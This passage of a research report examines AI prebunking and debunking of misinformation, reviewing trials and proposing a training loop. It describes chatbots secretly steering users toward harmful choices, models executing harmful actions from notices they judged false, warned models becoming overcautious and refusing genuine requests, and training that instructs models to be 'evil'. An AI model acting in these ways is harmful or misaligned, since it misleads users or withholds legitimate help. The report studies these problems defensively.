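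Researchers could add a prebunk to that design fairly cheaply. Suppose a chatbot raises people's confidence in a conspiracy theory by 12 points, about as much as GPT-4o did, and a prebunk halves that increase to 6. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the prebunk's effect is 0.3 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 175 people per group to detect it reliably. Four groups could receive no preparation, a source warning, a technique-based prebunk, or an issue-based one. Half of each group could talk with a misleading chatbot and half with an honest one, to check that the preparation didn't simply make people reject whatever an AI told them. The resulting eight groups would need 1,400 people in total, fewer than half as many as Orchinik and Rand recruited.

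Finding out which prebunk works best would take a much larger trial. If one reduced the chatbot's effect by two points more than another, the difference would be 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting it would take almost 1,600 people per group. It would make sense to start with the smaller trial and give the misleading chatbot the text of the prebunk, to test whether the prebunk still works when the chatbot can respond to it.

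## AI models that prebunk and how they could be trained to do it

Tarnbridge's leaflet is the same for everyone, and the town clerk can't rewrite it each time the plan's supporters find a new argument. A language model could write a new prebunk in minutes, or talk a resident through one and answer questions. Researchers have begun testing such prebunks on people, though the attack that followed in their trials was a written text rather than a chatbot that could argue back.

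### Prebunks written by AI

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write prebunks for a trial with 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Each prebunk covered either errors in the voter rolls or claims about non-citizens voting. About 11% of participants read their material as an article, and the rest chatted with GPT-4o, which went through the same material and asked for their reactions. The control group received AI-written material on another subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles promoting rumours on their topic. In mid-November, after the election, 4,385 of them answered the trial's questions again.

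The table shows the difference the prebunk made, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Straight after | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rumours on the prebunk's topic | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (could be chance) |

These effects are small, but the articles had raised belief in the control group by only about 0.19 points. The prebunk more than cancelled that increase, and over 60% of its effect on belief remained at the follow-up. Like the Tarnbridge chatbot's answer, the rumours concern who gets to vote, and one of them often comes with accusations of an official cover-up.

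Linegar and colleagues take the effect on the other topic as a sign of broader resistance. However, the chatbot also had general facts about election security, which would have countered rumours on either topic. The effect may have been larger on the other topic because participants hadn't just read two articles promoting rumours about it.

The prebunk raised confidence in the vote count most among Republicans, who had the least to begin with. Their confidence rose far more after their candidate won, which would have hidden most of any remaining effect of the prebunk.

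The chat and the article worked about equally well against the rumours, though the article version of the study had only 624 participants, too few to reveal a small difference. Articles are much cheaper to distribute and may need little human supervision. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes a companion study of 4,293 voters. Once experts had refined the AI's instructions, its articles worked as well without further human review as with it.

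A chatbot may prebunk better if it makes people come up with some of the arguments themselves. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Forty on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Forty acts as a debating partner and pushes users to develop and rehearse their own rebuttals. In an experiment with 65 people, it protected true beliefs about health against a misleading text better than reading about the topic or writing a refutation did, after the researchers adjusted for how easily each person was swayed to begin with.

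Szabó and colleagues call the advantage "nuanced", and the sample was small. The misleading text came right after the lesson, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts. But the result suggests why the election chatbot did no better than an article. That chatbot followed a script and supplied the refutations itself, whereas Forty's users had to produce some.

### What debunking dialogues add

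There is more evidence that AI can talk people out of beliefs they already hold. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a 2025 report supported by an organisation that works against antisemitism, studied 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and gave their evidence for it. One group then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Another group talked to the same model about working from home, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

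The debunking dialogue reduced belief substantially compared with the controls. It also improved opinions of Jews among participants whose opinions had been unfavourable at the start. These results are encouraging for efforts to counter extreme views, because they suggest that factual arguments can weaken beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice.

Such dialogues can help even when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports experiments on the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Within 11 days of each event, people who suspected a conspiracy had a debunking dialogue with a language model, read a list of the known facts, or chatted about something else. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points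 out of 100 compared with the unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with the list of facts.

Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often asked people what would change their minds, or pointed out that missing information isn't proof of a cover-up. The point about missing information would also suit a prebunk against AI that presents extreme views as forbidden truths, because it doesn't depend on knowing which claim will come next.

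A debunking dialogue could act as a prebunk for the next conspiracy theory, but the evidence is mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of the second, as described earlier. For the Kirk experiment, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports no reliable effect on participants' beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later. Participants did score about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

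Debunking is also easier in one respect, because the participant tells the model exactly what they believe and why, and the model can respond to that. A model that prebunks has to predict what the other chatbot will say.

### Preparing the models themselves

An assistant searching the web for a resident might find forty forum accounts praising heritage-weighted voting and repeat their claims. Researchers have therefore tried giving prebunks to models as well as people.

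Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, asked models to consider what a text's author might be trying to achieve, such as setting social groups against one another, before judging whether the text was disinformation. They tested the method on five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B. On English texts, it beat competing approaches by 9% on average, and the gains were larger in other languages.

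However, it may not help against paltering. The researchers assume that credible articles are written without malicious intent, so their scheme doesn't cover authors who deliberately mislead people with accurate figures.

A model may also recognise that a message is false and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, for example about payments or changed deadlines, and asked them to carry out the instructions with simulated tools. The models first rated each notice's credibility. When they rated it low, they still took the harmful action between 27% and 99% of the time, depending on the model.

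Kanaan and colleagues tested every model without preparation, after a plain warning, and after a prebunk with a refuted example. The table shows how often the models carried out the harmful action in each case. The last column shows how often they completed the matching genuine requests, first without the warning and then with it.

| Model | No preparation | Plain warning | Prebunk | Genuine requests completed |
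|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 63% | 96%, then 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 82% | 99%, then 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100%, then 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 57% | 99%, then 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 11% | 89%, then 48% |

The prebunk didn't beat the plain warning on any of the five models. In an earlier, smaller study by the same team, a prebunk with a worked example beat the warning on one of three models, Gemma 2 27B. Harmful actions by that model fell from 77% to 44% with the warning and to 23% with the prebunk. The two did about equally well on Gemma 2 9B, and the warning did better on Llama 3.1 8B.

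So adding a refuted example doesn't reliably help models. This is weak evidence about people, who are misled for different reasons. Suspicion can also make a model much less useful. The warning prevented most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions, but the model then failed to complete about half of the genuine requests.

### What training could aim for

All these models were following instructions in a prompt. A developer could instead train a model to protect its users, but "protect" could mean several things, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

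The most direct aim is a model that refuses to mislead people. GPT-5.2's refusals to argue for conspiracy theories show that a developer can largely achieve this, although models told to be truthful can still mislead people with true statements. Refusal protects people only while they are using that model. A resident whose assistant declines to promote heritage-weighted voting has learned nothing that would help them resist a chatbot that does promote it.

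A developer could also train a model to recognise manipulation. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) describes rewarding models for good answers so that they learn to identify hateful and propagandistic memes and explain their verdicts. Modzelewski and colleagues trained small models to label the intentions behind disinformation. The best scored about 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best large general-purpose model scored 0.57 without such training.

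In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 easily spotted appeals to authority and fear, but several models did very badly at spotting attacks on someone's reputation. The chatbot makes roughly this kind of attack in the Tarnbridge answer when it says that political scientists are lying to keep their jobs.

A third aim is to warn users at the right moment, because detecting manipulation doesn't protect them by itself. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in a study of 488 Americans who sought advice from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. After the third reply, some participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw a label on each manipulative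 reply and could click to see which phrase was manipulative and why. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards what the chatbot was promoting than the beliefs of people who saw no labels.

That is a much larger benefit than the cartoon dog's alerts achieved, but the labels had an unrealistic advantage. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it would use, and the labels came from those notes, which a real persuader wouldn't share. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers matched those of two human judges hardly more often than chance, though the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The trial also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have ignored good advice that carried a mistaken label.

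Training can make a model more cautious about false claims, but it may also make the model too cautious with genuine requests. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal and advice to check an official source, and 249 genuine ones. On real scams and false claims that the models hadn't seen, the rate of harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 87% to 16% for Gemma 2 9B. Llama still completed 97% of genuine requests, but Gemma completed only 84%.

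Much of this protection depended on asking the models to rate each notice first. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was still 71% for Llama and 44% for Gemma. A user asking for help wouldn't usually ask for a rating as well.

The most ambitious aim is to build a model that teaches people a skill they keep after the conversation ends. GPT-4o wrote the election prebunks and ran the Forty chatbot without special training for either task. No published work appears to have trained a model using people's later judgement as the measure of success.

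### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. A version from before October 2026, reproduced on the developer site CSDN, says that OpenAI won't allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. An operator who used ChatGPT to promote heritage-weighted voting across Tarnbridge would violate both parts of that commitment. It is less clear how the commitment would apply to one resident who asks for the best arguments for the plan.

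OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't tell models to avoid contested views. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes an earlier version: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." A warning can also be a form of agenda if a model attaches it to only one side's arguments.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A good prebunk tries to do this too, although that doesn't mean OpenAI has trained models to prebunk.

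*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier position on manipulation probably still holds. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Prebunking involves many difficult cases, such as an honest campaigner with a misleading slogan.

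Written principles also take time to affect behaviour. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The article compares OpenAI's approach to the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its models.

### A proposed training loop

The following proposal for training a model to teach a lasting skill is untested. The nearest existing design is a system by Volkova and colleagues with separate AI agents for writing manipulative text, detecting it, rewriting it and assessing the result. Their experiments used an existing set of manipulative texts, and software scored the rewritten versions for qualities such as sentiment. No readers took part, so the experiments can't show whether the system makes people harder to mislead.

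The proposed loop would put people's judgement at the centre:

1. The model in training has a short conversation with a volunteer. It knows that someone may try to mislead the volunteer about an invented town's policy, but not which arguments they will use.
2. A week later, the volunteer talks to a second model, the simulated persuader, without any help. The persuader sometimes uses forbidden truths, secret agreement and pleasant names, and sometimes only a dry list of selected facts.
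3. Other volunteers instead hear an honest case for something unpopular.
4. Everyone then judges a set of claims about the policy they discussed, some fair and some misleading. Their answers determine the reward for the model in training.

The honest cases keep the model from being rewarded for making people suspicious of everything. They should resemble the misleading cases as closely as possible. For example, a speaker might say that nobody on the council dares to admit the summer fair loses money, and point to the published accounts. This uses the forbidden-truth frame, but the claim is true and anyone can check it. A volunteer who has learned to reject every supposed taboo will misjudge this case.

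One possible reward is

R = Δd′ − λ × ΔF

Here Δd′ is the improvement in discernment compared with volunteers who had no prebunk, and ΔF is the increase in the share of fair claims that people reject. The designer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty on ΔF. Discernment already falls when people reject more fair claims, but the extra penalty accounts for the harm to honest speakers.

The two invented lessons in the earlier discussion of discernment show how this would work. With λ set to 1, the lesson that added only suspicion would earn a reward of about −0.2, because it raised F by 16 percentage points and left d′ almost unchanged. The lesson that improved judgement would earn about 0.4, because it raised d′ by 0.42 and did not change F. A system that rewarded only the number of misleading claims people caught would have given both lessons the same score.

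Volunteers should take the test a week after the lesson because the goal is a skill that lasts. They should take it only once, since an extra test straight after the lesson could reinforce what they learned.

A model trained this way might begin with something like:

> The "heritage-weighted voting" plan would stop newcomers from voting in town elections. Its supporters say long-time residents understand the town better. Suppose a neighbour tells you that experts secretly support the plan. What would you ask? I can play the neighbour and try to answer.

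This states the plan in plain words, includes its supporters' reason, and makes the resident practise.

### The cost of asking people

The main practical difficulty is the number of volunteers needed. With about 175 people per group, as in the trial suggested earlier, comparing 100 candidate prebunks with a control group would require more than 17,500 people. One round would take at least a week and would cost about $130,000 if each person were paid $7.50, as in the briefing trial by Guo and colleagues. Training a model usually takes many more than 100 comparisons.

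Simulated volunteers would be far cheaper than human ones, but they are a poor substitute. The briefing that Guo and colleagues tested improved language models' judgement much more than people's. A model rewarded only for its effect on simulated readers might therefore become good at teaching other models rather than people. A reasonable compromise would be to use simulations to discard the worst prebunks and people to choose among the rest, checking regularly that simulated and human readers still agree.

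### Training on bad examples

A model that writes weakened examples of manipulation has to learn what manipulation looks like, and careless training could make it more manipulative. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on insecure computer code labeled with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model learned to copy the warnings along with the code, and it produced insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the training examples had no warnings and 16.7% without this training.

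The experiment used one small model and only code, so the result might not hold for a large model and political arguments. The results from Kanaan and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid the problem. Their models read false notices but practised writing refusals, whereas Enkhbayar's practised writing the bad code itself. In the loop, the simulated persuader could likewise write the manipulative speeches, and the other model could be trained only on its own replies.

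*Inoculation prompting* is a way of training AI models on flawed examples and, despite its name, doesn't involve warning anyone about manipulation. During training, a developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as one telling the model that it is malicious, and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) reports that models then behave better. One explanation is that the instruction already produces the bad behaviour, so training does less to change how the model acts without it.

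However, a second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), found that its models rarely behaved badly by default but did so readily when told "You are evil". The method might keep a prebunking model from behaving badly by default, but an operator could still prompt it to do so.

### The model as gatekeeper

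When a large AI company's model warns people about political arguments, the warning could look like proof that the powerful decide what everyone else may think. That worry is partly justified, because whoever chooses the fair and misleading claims used in training decides what the model will treat as manipulation.

Existing definitions of manipulation could easily lead a model to flag legitimate criticism. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) lists raising doubts about information from institutions, such as the news media, as a sign of manipulation. The Tarnbridge chatbot does this, but so does a reporter who exposes a false official statement. A model that treated all such doubts as manipulation would protect institutions from criticism they deserved.

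The model can reduce the problem by giving reasons instead of verdicts. In the ADL study, the debunking dialogue worked better than the control conditions, including one in which participants were only told their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The election prebunks also reduced belief in the rumours among Republicans, the group most inclined to believe them. So distrust doesn't always stop people from listening, at least in a study they agreed to join.

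Letting users choose whether to have the lesson would also help, and so would letting outsiders inspect the claims used in training. But residents who believe the chatbot's story about frightened political scientists might not trust those outsiders.

### Political bias in the warnings

The labels a model learns from could make it object more readily to one side's rhetoric, even if nobody intends this. For example, the scheme by Modzelewski and colleagues has a label for the intention to undermine international organisations and alliances, such as by presenting the European Union as authoritarian. Their fact-checkers applied the label only to articles they had judged to be disinformation, but a model could still learn to associate criticism of the EU with lying, and then warn people about an honest critic.

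Developers could test for this with mirrored arguments. One version would call for taking the vote away from Tarnbridge's newcomers, and the other would use the same rhetorical devices to call for taking it away from the old families. A fair model should warn about both equally often.

Checking whether a model gives equal numbers of warnings about each side's real political messages would be a worse test. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, so a fair fact-checker would have corrected them more often. Users who saw only the totals might reasonably suspect bias. That suspicion alone could weaken the lesson, since the Americans who read that ChatGPT favoured the other party were less persuaded by its accurate arguments.

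### Helping persuaders

The loop would also produce a record of which arguments mislead people even after a prebunk. Someone could reverse the reward and train a model to make people's judgement worse.

It is unclear how much this would add, since ordinary models are already persuasive, but a persuader trained specifically to overcome prebunks would be a new danger. The safest version of the loop would therefore leave the simulated persuader untrained, use only invented policies, and keep the conversations private. But the prebunking model would then get less practice against opponents that adapt.

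### Operators who won't use it

The operator of the Tarnbridge chatbot has no reason to install a model that prebunks. Even if a developer trains its model to prebunk, the operator can run a different one.

The training would therefore have to go into a different assistant that residents already use or that the town library offers. That assistant would have to reach them before the chatbot does, because it can't see their conversations with the chatbot. Even if it could, it would face the same detection problem that Smith and colleagues had when they didn't have the persuader's notes.

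Suppose a conversation with the library's assistant halves the chatbot's influence, but only 40% of residents have one before they use the chatbot. The average influence across the town would fall by 20%. The real benefit could be smaller, because the residents who accept the library's offer may be those least likely to believe the chatbot anyway. Everyone else would still need the paper leaflet.
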